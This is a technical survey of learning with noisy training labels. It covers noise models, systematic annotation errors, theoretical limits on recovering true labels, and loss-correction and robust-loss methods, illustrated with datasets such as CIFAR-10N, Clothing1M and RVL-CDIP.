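# Noisy-label learning, data valuation and sample reweighting as defences against corrupted training labels

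## What wrong training labels are and how they are described

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object they show or medical scans paired with a diagnosis. Usually, some of the labels are wrong, and a model trained on them can learn the mistakes along with the task. Researchers call this problem label noise. Defences change how the model trains, remove or correct doubtful examples, or give some examples less weight than others.

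CIFAR-10N is a set of photographs with several competing sets of labels. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, whose official labels researchers treat as correct. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images again, with three workers per image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among the three reduced this to 9.03%. They also built a deliberately bad set by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one, and 40.21% of its labels are wrong. ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, was trained on the same images with different labels. It classified 92.9% of test images correctly after training on the official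 labels, 87.8% after training on the majority vote and 77.7% after training on the worst set.

### Noise models

The clean label of an example is its correct label. The noisy label is the label recorded in the training data, which may be right or wrong. The noise rate is the share of training examples whose recorded label is wrong. Which label counts as correct is sometimes a matter of convention. In CIFAR-100N, which has 100 fine-grained classes and a noise rate of 40.20%, workers often answered "man" for pictures of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

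Researchers use a table called a transition matrix to show which classes people or programs confuse, since a noise rate does not include this information. The entry *T<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that an example whose true class is *i* has the recorded label *j*. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label.

Symmetric noise flips labels at random, with every wrong class equally likely. With *K* classes and a noise rate of ε, each diagonal entry is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(*K* − 1). For three classes and a noise rate of 30%:

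| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Truck | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The same published rate of symmetric noise can mean different shares of wrong labels, depending on how the noise is defined. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, distinguish a version that excludes the true class from the random draw, as above, from one that includes it. In the second version, some "flipped" labels are still correct, so a nominal rate of 40% with ten classes means that 36% of labels are wrong.

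Class-dependent noise has a rate that depends on the true class but on nothing else about the example. An invented matrix might look like this:

| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate is again 30%, but now almost all the errors are mix-ups between cats and dogs. Experimenters often use an extreme form, pair-flip noise, in which all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

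Under instance-dependent noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends on the example's features. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a sharp one. Each input *x* has its own matrix *T*(*x*), so a single matrix no longer describes the errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives statisticians' terms for the three models: noise completely at random, at random, and not at random. All three describe errors that arise without intent. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) separates such errors from poisoning attacks, in which an adversary picks the errors to do harm.

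### Systematic error

A systematic error is a label error that follows from recognisable features of the example, so that a model can learn to reproduce it. Suppose an annotator labels every pickup truck as an automobile. The pickup labels in the training data are then consistent, and a model learns the error as readily as it learns correct labels. If the same number of wrong labels were scattered at random over all the trucks, correctly labelled pickups would outnumber the mislabelled ones, and the model would learn the correct label. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with figures that software extracts from scientific papers, makes the same distinction. It argues that correct values outnumber random errors, but that repeated errors can become the local majority, and then no statistical check can distinguish them from correct values.

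*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) measured how much the pattern of label errors matters when the noise rate is fixed. The researchers had BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, label 50,000 patches of lymph-node tissue, some with metastatic cancer. It got 27.2% wrong. For comparison, they took the correct labels and flipped 27.2% at random. They then trained the same kind of network on each set, together with between 10 and 1,000 expert labels, and scored it by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance). Training with random flips gave an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. Training with BiomedCLIP's errors gave 0.84 to 0.85, about what BiomedCLIP scores on its own, because the network had learned to reproduce BiomedCLIP's labels, including the wrong ones.

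Other experiments also show that label errors reduce accuracy more when they follow a pattern than when they are random. On CIFAR-10, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports 85.35% accuracy under heavy random noise and 40.72% when the same share of labels was consistently changed to the next class in the list. The difference persists at low noise rates. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), where a small model learns from labels written by a language model, 3.5% symmetric noise lowers accuracy by an estimated 0.1 points, and 3.5% noise between easily confused answers lowers it by 1.3 points.

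Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones, however. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings per image, Xu and colleagues found that models trained on BiomedCLIP's labels, 28.3% of which were wrong, scored 0.03 to 0.04 AUC higher than models trained on labels randomly flipped at the same rate. Most of the findings are rare. If 20 patients in 1,000 have a condition, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 14 true positives among some 277 false ones. BiomedCLIP could only tell normal from abnormal images, but that distinction still carried some information about most of the diseases. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on how the errors relate to the task.

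### Where wrong labels come from

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute human annotators' errors to a combination of item difficulty, lasting traits of the annotator (a lack of expertise, a bias towards one answer) and passing conditions such as fatigue or distraction. They applied this scheme to 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. Error rates varied much more between items than between annotators, and the odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for the rest. Ambiguity was partly inferred from the annotations themselves, which inflates the ninefold figure by an unknown amount.

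Datasets scraped from the web can take their labels from the text around each image instead of from an annotator. Clothing1M holds a million pictures from shopping sites in 14 classes. Its makers kept a picture if exactly one class name appeared in the surrounding text, and used that name as the label. Li and Zhu put the noise rate at about 38.5%. Food-101N, with 310,009 pictures of 101 dishes from search engines and review sites, has a noise rate of about 18.4%. Reported rates range from 8.0% to 38.5% across the real datasets covered in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020).

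The third source of wrong labels is automatic labelling, often by a large model that labels data for a smaller one. For example, BiomedCLIP has 400 million parameters, and the networks that learned from it had 8 to 89 million. The larger model can still be worse at the particular task, and it makes the same mistake on every similar input, so its errors are almost inevitably systematic.

### Evidence that human errors depend on the instance

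The CIFAR-10N figures suggest that human labelling errors are not spread evenly across images. If the three workers had erred independently, each on about 18% of the images, roughly 44% of the images would have at least one wrong label. The actual share is 40%, so the errors cluster on particular images or classes. Some of this clustering is clearly by class, since trucks and automobiles are labelled as each other about 25 to 30% of the time.

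To test whether the true class alone explained the pattern of wrong labels, Wei and colleagues used a trained network to sort the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures, and computed a separate row of the transition matrix for each cluster. If the noise depended only on class, the five rows would match apart from chance differences. Instead, deer in one cluster received a different mix of wrong labels from deer in another. A test against synthetic noise with the same overall matrix gave a p-value of 1.8 × 10<sup>−36</sup>, which probably overstates the certainty because the test pools ten rounds of measurements on the same images. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Ordinary training on the worst human labels gave a test accuracy 9 points lower than training on synthetic labels with the same matrix, though the gap was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100N.

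Chen, Ye and colleagues, in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, put Clothing1M to a different test. Suppose its noise were class-dependent. A picture would then hold no clue to its recorded label beyond its true class, and the best possible guess would be the label that annotators or programs most often record for that class. This puts a floor under the error of any classifier on noisy labels it has not seen:

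1 − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* max<sub>*j*</sub> *T<sub>ij</sub>*

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of examples in class *i*. For Clothing1M the floor comes to about 38%. The authors trained a network on half of the million images and compared its predictions with the recorded labels of the other half. It disagreed with only 16% of them. For 500,000 images, a standard bound on sampling error puts the probability of a gap that wide below 10<sup>−21250</sup>. The matrix itself is an estimate from a small hand-checked subset, so the exponent should not be taken literally, but an estimation error of 22 percentage points would be needed to rescue the assumption. The likelier explanation is that the network had found features that predict the wrong labels.

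### Memorisation and early learning

Large neural networks can fit labels that have no relation to the inputs. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real and random data and concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. In one experiment, they trained a network from 100 different random starts, each time for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, because some fit the common patterns and some do not. With random data, the examples differed far less in how often they were classified correctly.

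In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tracked memorisation over 200 passes through MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with symmetric noise. As the network fitted more of the wrong labels, its predictions carried more information about them. On held-out digits with freshly drawn wrong labels, its predictions carried almost no information about those labels, because the network had memorised individual wrong labels rather than learned a pattern that carries over to new examples.

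The usual explanation for why memorisation comes second is based on gradients, the adjustments that each example contributes to the network's weights. Correctly labelled sevens all push the weights in much the same direction, while sevens with random wrong labels push in many directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits the correct examples, their gradients shrink, and the wrong labels account for most of the remaining gradient. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a two-stage theory along these lines.

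Most defences use the interval between the two stages. The most common heuristic, the small-loss rule, treats an example's label as probably correct if the model fits the example easily early in training. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the recorded label.

Networks do not always learn clean labels before noisy ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks memorised noisy labels slightly faster than clean ones on modular arithmetic, and also early in MNIST training, when every update used the whole training set. Few people train large models that way, so the finding is more a limit on the theory than a practical concern. Instance-dependent noise is a bigger worry. Chen and colleagues generated it from the errors of a trained network, and found that models fitted such labels more easily than random ones and reached a lower peak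 accuracy before memorisation took over. On MNIST, test accuracy began to fall very early in training. The explanation of early learning predicts this, because wrong labels that share a feature push the weights in the same direction, just as correct ones do.

### Trusted sets and the families of defence

Ordinary testing does not catch these errors, because a model scores well for repeating them when the held-out data contains them too. The disagreement on Clothing1M is as low as 16% partly because the model repeats wrong labels, so the figure makes the model look better than it is. A trusted set, which is a small set of examples with carefully checked labels, can help by guiding training or evaluating the result. Clothing1M comes with about 72,000 hand-checked images, and Food-101N with 60,000 human judgements of whether a label is right. A much smaller trusted set can still be useful. In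 the tissue experiment, a network trained on only 100 expert labels reached an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.851 when Xu and colleagues added 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP.

Whether a defence needs a trusted set is one of the main practical differences between the families.

| Family | What it does | What it needs besides the noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the loss function | Makes training less sensitive to wrong labels, or corrects for a known pattern of errors | For robust losses, at most a tuning setting; for corrections, an estimate of the transition matrix |
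| Filtering and relabelling | Finds suspect examples, then drops them, replaces their labels or uses them without labels | Losses or predictions from a training run, and a cut-off, often from an estimated noise rate; for relabelling, a person or model to supply the new label |
| Reweighting | Gives suspect examples less influence during training | Losses for each example, or a trusted set to judge them against |
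| Data valuation | Gives each example a number for how much it helps or harms the trained model | A measure of performance, preferably on a trusted set, and either many retrainings or access to gradients |

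## When wrong labels can be ignored and when no method can recover the truth

With enough data, a model learns the correct answers despite some kinds of label error, even when the errors are numerous, but other kinds prevent this however much noisy data it has. *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of the difference, based on the fact that a learner with only noisy labels can at best discover how often each kind of example receives each label.

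### Relative signal strength

Take a problem with two classes. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an example with features *x* truly belongs to class 1, and *q*(*x*) the probability that its recorded label is class 1. The best possible classifier picks class 1 wherever *p*(*x*) is above ½. Noise-ignorant training, which treats the noisy labels as if they were all correct, aims at a classifier that picks class 1 wherever *q*(*x*) is above ½. The clean margin is *p*(*x*) − ½ and the noisy margin is *q*(*x*) − ½. Relative signal strength is the noisy margin divided by the clean margin, with negative values replaced by zero:

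*S*(*x*) = max { (*q*(*x*) − ½) / (*p*(*x*) − ½), 0 }

If, among images with certain features, 90% are cats and 60% are labelled "cat", the signal is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If only 30% were labelled "cat", the noisy margin would be −0.2, the ratio would be negative and the signal would be zero. The signal is therefore zero wherever the most likely recorded label differs from the most likely true one. There, a model becomes less accurate on the true labels as it gets better at predicting the recorded ones. Where *p*(*x*) is exactly ½, both answers are equally good, and Zhu and colleagues set the signal to infinity.

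The signal also determines how precisely a learner must estimate the label frequencies. At a signal of 0.2, a classifier whose rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is one percentage point above the minimum can have a true error five points above the minimum.

With more than two classes, the definition uses the gap between the highest probability and that of each class other than the most likely one. It divides each gap in the recorded labels by the same gap in the true labels, and the smallest ratio is the signal. If the true probabilities of three classes are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25, recorded probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 give a signal of 0.69. Recorded probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 are closer to the truth overall by KL divergence, the usual statistical measure, but their signal is slightly lower, at 0.67. A classifier only has to find the most likely class, so errors in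 the other probabilities matter only if they could make another class look more likely.

### An example with 40% noise and one with 8%

Consider an invented task of sorting emails into spam and legitimate mail. We assume that an email's features fully determine its true class, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

In case A, annotators flip 40% of all labels at random. If *r* is the flip rate, then *q*(*x*) − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p*(*x*) − ½), so the signal is 1 − 2*r* = 0.2 for every email. The same relation holds for the error rates of whole classifiers. Diochnos shows that a classifier disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of *r* plus (1 − 2*r*) times its true error. A classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 41% of the noisy labels, and one with a true error of 15% disagrees with 43%. The better classifier still disagrees less, but the gap is two percentage points instead of ten,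 so detecting it takes more data.

Diochnos also gives a formula for how many examples are enough when a learner chooses from a finite list of classifiers and one of them is perfect. The number grows with the noise rate *r* as 1/(1 − 2*r*)<sup>2</sup>, so it is 25 times as large at 40% noise as at zero noise. With 1,000 classifiers, the formula gives about 8,500 examples at zero noise and 212,000 at 40% noise for 95% confidence that the true error is below 5%.

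In case B, a tenth of the emails are newsletters that people signed up for. All of them are legitimate, but annotators mark 80% of them as spam. They make no other mistakes, so the noise rate is only 8%. For a newsletter, the true probability of spam is 0 and the recorded probability is 0.8. The ratio of the margins is 0.3/(−0.5) = −0.6, and the signal is zero. More data only makes the learner more likely to classify newsletters as spam. It ends up misclassifying all of them, which is 10% of the emails. This is higher than the 8% noise rate because the learner also misclassifies the fifth of newsletters that were labelled correctly.

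### Why noisy data alone cannot identify a systematic error

A cleverer method would not help in case B, because quite different facts about newsletters would produce the same data:

| Truth about newsletters | Wrong labels among newsletters | Noise rate overall | Newsletters labelled "spam" | Best answer for a newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are legitimate | 80% | 8% | 80% | Legitimate |
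| All are spam | 20% | 2% | 80% | Spam |
| 80% are spam, but the features do not show which | None | 0% | 80% | Spam |

Any learning rule, whether it changes the loss, filters, reweights or works some other way, receives the same data in both worlds and so gives the same answers. A rule that calls newsletters spam is wrong about all of them in the first world, and one that calls them legitimate is wrong about all of them in the second. A rule that tosses a coin is wrong about half of them in both. No rule can guarantee an error below 5% of all emails in both worlds, even with unlimited data. This kind of proof constructs noise that makes two different truths produce identical data. Diochnos calls it the method of induced distributions.

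Something close to the newsletter example occurs in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories that researchers use to test document classifiers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven annotators spent about two years checking every document and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The errors often went in a consistent direction. For example, 83.9% of the documents moved out of "letter" were memos. The collection also contains 494 pages with the words "image not available", typically a placeholder for a missing document. No category fits these pages, but 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test data, including 11 with a different label.

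The original release of RVL-CDIP did not define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write definitions before anyone could call a label wrong. Some of these definitions were judgment calls. For example, bank checks appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and the team assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there. Collecting more of the same documents would not settle such cases, because the documents do not contain information about what the labels are supposed to mean.

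### Bounds for every learning rule

Zhu and colleagues turn this argument into a general lower bound. They consider all problems in which at least a share 1 − ε of the examples has a signal above some level κ. Here ε is the largest permitted share of examples with little or no signal, and not a noise rate. For every learning rule, some problem of this kind leads to an expected excess error of at least

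((*K* − 1)/*K*) · ε + Ω( (1/κ) · √(1/*n*) )

Excess error is the learned classifier's true error minus that of the best possible classifier. *K* is the number of classes, *n* is the number of training examples, and Ω(…) means "at least a constant times". The first term comes from a construction like the newsletter example. All the examples in the region without signal carry the same label, but their true class is equally likely to be any of the *K* classes, so any answer is right with probability 1/*K*. This term does not depend on *n*. The second term shrinks as *n* grows and is larger when the signal is weak.

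Noise-ignorant training comes close to this limit. Its expected excess error is at most

ε + Õ( (1/κ) · √(*V*/*n*) )

where Õ(…) means "at most a constant times, ignoring logarithmic factors". *V* is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the available set of classifiers is. The proof assumes that the training examples are independent draws, that training finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels, and that the set includes the best possible predictor of those labels.

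In case B, ε is 0.1, so with unlimited data the lower bound is 5% and the upper bound is 10%. With ten classes, the bounds would be 9% and 10%. The gap exists because a learner could guess at random on the examples with no signal and sometimes be right, but only if it knew which examples those were, and real learners rarely do.

Noise-ignorant training is therefore nearly optimal, but only in the worst case. The lower bound says that for each learning rule there is a problem on which that rule does badly, so a specialised method can still do better on a particular dataset. The result also applies only to learners with no outside information. For a large neural network that can memorise its training labels, *V* is so large that the upper bound is uninformative. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods often beat noise-ignorant training of a whole network by a wide margin. In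 their own experiments, they instead train a simple classifier on features from a pretrained model.

A weak signal is also less of a problem than no signal, since a learner with enough data can still find the right answer. Zhu and colleagues prove a second upper bound for problems in which few examples have a signal close to zero. The permanent part of the error is then at most the share of examples whose signal is exactly zero, but the rest of the bound shrinks more slowly as data is added. If the share of examples with a positive signal below κ is at most proportional to κ, halving the rest of the bound takes about 16 times as much data instead of four times.

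That share can be small even when the noise rate is high. About 40% of the worst human labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on these noisy ones, compared their predicted probabilities, and estimated that at most 4% of the images have no signal. The estimate is rough because it depends on how good the two classifiers are. But it is far below the 15 points of accuracy that ResNet-34 lost on these labels, so most of that loss probably comes from memorisation and other training failures that a better method could avoid.

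### Immunity to noise

A problem is immune to label noise if, for every example, the most likely recorded label is also the most likely true label. Training that ignores the noise then approaches the best possible accuracy as the dataset grows, provided the upper bound's assumptions hold.

Symmetric noise can be ignored up to a high rate, because the correct label stays the most common one as long as the noise rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At 89% noise with ten classes, the correct label still appears 11% of the time and each wrong label 9.9%. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with increasing shares of random wrong labels. Its accuracy stayed close to the best achievable until the noise rate neared 90%, then collapsed.

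They also prove that no other kind of noise gives immunity for every possible problem. The noise can be instance-dependent, meaning that the flip rate differs between examples, but the errors at each point must spread evenly over the wrong classes. If the features always determine the true class, immunity only requires the correct label to be the most common one for every kind of example.

The invented cat, dog and truck matrix from the previous section shows the difference. In it, 55% of cats and 38% of dogs are labelled "cat", and nearly all the others are labelled "dog". If every photograph is unambiguous, the correct label is always the most common, and the noise is harmless in the long run. But a blurry photograph with a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog has a 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.48 probability of being labelled "cat" and a 0.50 probability of being labelled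 "dog", so the learner picks the less likely animal. The same happens to every cat-or-dog photograph whose chance of being a cat is between 50% and about 65%.

### A related bound for two classes

Im and Grigas (2023) had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They assume that, for each kind of example, the rate at which positives are labelled negative plus the rate at which negatives are labelled positive is at most some ρ below 1. Training that ignores the noise then has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Every learning rule has an excess error of at least ρ/16 on some problem, however large the dataset.

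The proof again uses two worlds with identical noisy data. With ρ = 0.8, one kind of example is truly positive 83% of the time in the first world, and annotators flip 40% of its positives. In the second world it is positive 17% of the time, and annotators flip 40% of its negatives. In both worlds, half of this kind's recorded labels are positive. Both worlds also contain anchor points, examples whose true class is certain. They can be used to find the flip rates when all examples of a class share them, but not when each kind of example has its own.

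ρ does not distinguish the two email examples because it reflects only the highest combined flip rate. It is 0.8 both in case A, where the two flip rates are 40% each, and in case B, where annotators flip 80% of legitimate newsletters and nothing else. Im and Grigas's upper bound of 3ρ is then 240%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Relative signal strength separates the cases because it depends on which label is more common after the flips, and ε measures how many examples are affected.

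### Assumptions and information that escape the bound

The simplest solution is to assume that labels are right more often than wrong for every kind of example. Diochnos discusses a two-class version called Massart noise, in which the flip rate may vary but stays below some limit under 50%. Under this assumption the newsletters must be spam, because if they were legitimate, their flip rate would be 80%. The assumption is often reasonable, but nobody can check it with the noisy data. Diochnos notes that it can fail when an earlier model supplied the labels, because that model may be wrong more than half the time on some of the data.

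Another option is to assume class-dependent noise, which means that newsletters cannhave a separate error rate. Loss correction, which the next section describes, usually relies on this assumption. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even then, different clean distributions can produce exactly the same noisy data, so the learner needs a further assumption, such as the existence of anchor points, to tell them apart.

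Methods for instance-dependent noise often assume some regularity in the errors. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar examples have similar transition matrices. This makes estimation easier, but it would not by itself answer the newsletter question, because in each of the three worlds all newsletters share one matrix. *MIND* (2026) groups examples by their type of error and relies on the correct label being the most common in each group, which again rules out the world where annotators are mostly wrong about newsletters.

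Collecting more labels for each example can also help. According to *InstanT* (2023), three noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify its transition matrix, if the labels are informative in a technical sense. But the annotators must not share a misconception. If every annotator independently calls 80% of newsletters spam, three labels per newsletter look the same whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) instead adds a confidence score to each label, which helps if annotators are less confident where they make more mistakes.

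A trusted set, by contrast, provides information about the true labels. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, experts check a small sample of the noisy data, and the method uses it to estimate how often each class is mislabelled. It then moves the decision threshold on the large noisy dataset from ½ to ½ − ½(ρ<sub>+</sub> − ρ<sub>−</sub>), where ρ<sub>+</sub> is the flip rate of positives and ρ<sub>−</sub> that of negatives. If spam is the positive class and the estimates for newsletters are ρ<sub>−</sub> = 0.8 and ρ<sub>+</sub> = 0, the threshold for newsletters rises to 0.9. Only 80% of newsletters are labelled "spam", so the method now classifies them as legitimate. The method requires the two flip rates to add up to less than 1 for every kind of example, and it treats examples near the threshold separately because small errors in the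 estimated rates could change their classification.

The trusted set must also include the affected examples. A random sample of 100 emails would contain about ten newsletters, and if experts found all ten to be legitimate, that would practically rule out the other two worlds in the table. If newsletters made up only 1% of the mail, a sample of 100 would contain none 37% of the time.

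## Changing the loss function

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss on the recorded labels. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a wrong label with a very low *p* produces a very large loss and strongly affects the model's weights. Loss correction uses the transition matrix to cancel the average effect of label errors. Robust losses need no matrix and limit how much a single label can affect training.

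### Backward correction

Suppose annotators mark 10% of spam emails as legitimate and 20% of legitimate emails as spam, whatever the emails look like. The transition matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) for spam and (0.2, 0.8) for legitimate mail.

For a given email and prediction, let *a* be the ordinary loss if the label is "spam" and *b* the ordinary loss if it is "legitimate". Backward correction replaces them with new losses *A* and *B*, whose average over the labelling errors must equal the ordinary loss on the true label:

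0.9*A* + 0.1*B* = *a* (for spam)

0.2*A* + 0.8*B* = *b* (for legitimate mail)

The solution is

*A* = (0.8*a* − 0.1*b*) / 0.7 and *B* = (0.9*b* − 0.2*a*) / 0.7

where 0.7 is the determinant of the matrix, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2. If the model gives an email an 80% probability of being spam, *a* is 0.223 and *b* is 1.609, so *A* is 0.025 and *B* is 2.006. When the email really is spam, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 2.006 = 0.223, which is *a*. The same calculation for a legitimate email gives *b*. On average, then, training on the noisy labels with the corrected loss is equivalent to training on the clean labels with the ordinary one.

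*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived this correction for two classes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended it to neural networks with any number of classes by multiplying the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of the transition matrix.

The average is right, but individual losses can be far from it, and more so as the two rows of the matrix become more alike. The table shows the corrected losses for the same 80% prediction on an email that really is spam:

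| Rows of the matrix | Determinant | Loss if labelled "spam" | Loss if labelled "legitimate" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.03 | 2.01 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| (0.7, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7) | 0.4 | −0.82 | 2.65 | 0.22 | 1.59 |
| (0.55, 0.45), (0.45, 0.55) | 0.1 | −6.02 | 7.85 | 0.22 | 6.90 |

Estimating the average equally well takes about 135 times as many examples with the last matrix as with the first. When the determinant is zero, the rows are identical, so the recorded label contains no information about the true one and the matrix has no inverse. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound whose main term grows as one divided by the determinant. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) prove a similar bound for every kind of label corruption that a linear map can undo, including missing labels.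 Their bound grows in proportion to the largest possible value of the corrected loss.

Corrected losses can also be negative, and with cross-entropy they have no lower limit, because *A* falls towards minus infinity as the model becomes certain that an email labelled "spam" is spam. A network large enough to memorise its labels can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain of them.

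For two classes, Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler correction that weights mistakes differently depending on the recorded label. With the flip rates above, mistakes on "legitimate" labels get a weight of 0.55 and mistakes on "spam" labels get 0.45, because flips from "legitimate" to "spam" are more common than the reverse. A single number sets both weights, so users who do not know the flip rates can tune it by cross-validation.

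### Forward correction

Forward correction changes the prediction that goes into the loss. The model gives probabilities for the true classes, the matrix converts them into probabilities for the recorded labels, and cross-entropy compares these with the label in the data. For example, if the model gives an email an 80% probability of being spam, the probability that its label is "spam" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. After training, the model predicts without the matrix.

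The conversion also limits the loss. Even if the model gives an email a 100% probability of being spam, the converted probability of a "legitimate" label is still 10%, so the loss cannot exceed −log 0.1, or about 2.3.

Patrini and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, forward correction leads to the same model as cross-entropy on clean labels. This guarantee covers only the best model, whereas the backward-corrected loss matches the clean-label loss on average for every model. Forward correction still did better in most of their experiments, perhaps because it doesn't require inverting the matrix. In one experiment, they relabelled 60% of the trucks in CIFAR-10 as automobiles, 60% of the birds as airplanes, and so on for five of the ten classes. With the true matrix, a 32-layer network reached 87.6% accuracy with forward correction and 74.3% with backward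 correction, compared with 53.6% for plain cross-entropy. Without the added noise, cross-entropy reached 90.1%.

Most trucks had the wrong label in this experiment, so ignoring the noise could not work even with unlimited data. The matrix showed that automobiles never received the label "truck", so a kind of image labelled "automobile" 60% of the time and "truck" 40% of the time must show trucks.

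Forward correction does not rule out memorisation, however. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that if each label comes mostly from its own class, a network that can fit every training label gets the lowest corrected loss by predicting all of them with certainty. The same is true of ordinary cross-entropy. Forward correction's guarantee assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover a network that memorises a finite training set.

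### Estimating the transition matrix

With a trusted set, researchers can estimate the matrix by counting how often examples of each true class receive each recorded label. Patrini and colleagues also give a method that needs only noisy data. It uses anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. If an email is certainly spam, the probabilities of its possible recorded labels form the spam row of the matrix.

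The method first trains an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each class, it then takes as an anchor point the example for which the network predicts that label with the highest probability. The predicted probabilities for this example become the row for that class in the matrix. A second network then trains with the corrected loss, which roughly doubles the computation. In most experiments, Patrini and colleagues used the example at the 97th percentile of predicted probability instead of the top one.

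This works only if every class has an anchor point and the network's probabilities are accurate. A network that has memorised its training labels predicts them with near certainty, so the estimated matrix shows hardly any noise.

Small classes also make the matrix hard to estimate, and a bad estimate can be worse than no correction. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. When Patrini and colleagues moved 60% of each class to a similar class, forward correction with the true matrix reached 68.4% accuracy, almost the same as training without noise. With the estimated matrix it reached 15.9%, slightly less than the 17.1% of plain cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu found the same problem with 40% symmetric noise, where forward correction reached 54.7% with the true matrix and 31.1% with the estimated one, against 48.2% for cross-entropy. The other experiments by Patrini and colleagues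 went better, and the median drop in accuracy from estimating the matrix was about 10 points.

Researchers have also applied loss correction to human preference data and to rewards in reinforcement learning, which later sections cover.

### The symmetry condition

A robust loss avoids the need for a matrix. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, the losses for all *K* possible labels add up to the same constant *C*:

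*L*(label 1) + *L*(label 2) + … + *L*(label *K*) = *C*

Under symmetric noise with rate *r*, the recorded label is correct with probability 1 − *r*, and each wrong label has probability *r*/(*K* − 1). If *L* is the loss on the true label, the losses on the wrong labels add up to *C* − *L*. The expected loss on the recorded label is therefore

(1 − *r*)*L* + (*r*/(*K* − 1))(*C* − *L*) = *rC*/(*K* − 1) + (1 − *rK*/(*K* − 1))*L*

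The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second is the clean loss times a factor that is positive as long as *r* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, so the noise shifts and rescales the loss without changing which model is best. With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 0.56.

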